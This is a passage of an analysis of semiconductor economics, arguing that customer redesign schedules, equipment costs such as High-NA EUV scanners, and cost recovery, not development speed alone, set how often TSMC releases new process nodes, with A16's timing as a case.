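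Customers also have to earn back what a redesign costs. Kevin Zhang of TSMC told Tom's Hardware in April that the company keeps improving each node so that customers can get the most from their design investment. For example, a company that builds an expensive product on N2P in 2027 can reuse its circuits on N2U for a cheaper one in 2028. TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and personal computers, usually with small gains and little redesign. For AI and other high-performance processors, it plans one every two years. Faster development might therefore give customers better yearly versions of existing nodes instead of more frequent full nodes.

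The chipmaker has its own costs to recover. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a node requires $12 billion of development and new tools and earns an extra $6 billion a year while it is the most advanced one on sale. If the next node arrives after 2.5 years, it earns $15 billion and makes a profit of $3 billion. If the interval is halved, it earns $7.5 billion and loses $4.5 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because older nodes keep earning money and many tools can be reused for the next node. AI could also reduce the loss by making development cheaper, but it would not lower the price of a scanner.

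TSMC's choice of scanners shows how much that price matters. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, can print finer patterns. Intel plans to use them for its 14A node, but TSMC has no plans to use them for any process through 2029. Zhang called them "very, very expensive" and praised his engineers for finding ways to keep shrinking chips without them. Since TSMC is trying to avoid one new generation of equipment, it is unlikely to want to replace its tools twice as often.

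These conditions all have to be met, so the slowest one decides:

interval = the longest of (slowest development stage, time customers need between redesigns, time needed to recover the cost of the node)

If AI cut development to the 12.3 months in the first table but customers wanted a redesign only every two years, the interval would be two years.

A16 may be an example of this. As noted earlier, Zhang attributes its move to 2027 to customers' timing, not to a late process, and Wei's remarks in October fit that account. UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點* reports him saying that whether a customer adopts A16's main feature, power wiring on the back of the wafer, depends on the product. Some AI accelerators may use it, while phones such as the iPhone do not. With fewer kinds of customer, the start of production depends more on the schedules of a few customers.

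Outsiders can't fully check the explanation, because a technical delay would have moved the published date in the same way. The Design & Reuse headline *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* supports the claim that the process was finished on time, but it conflicts with the 2027 date for volume production. Both dates could be right if the factory starts making A16 wafers in the last months of 2026 and customers' orders reach high volume in 2027.

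If Zhang is right, using AI to finish A16 six months earlier would only have made TSMC wait six months longer for its customers to be ready. Makers of AI processors are the customers most likely to pay for faster progress, since they gain the most from each improvement and care less about cost. Yet even they were not ready in 2026 for A16, which was designed for them.
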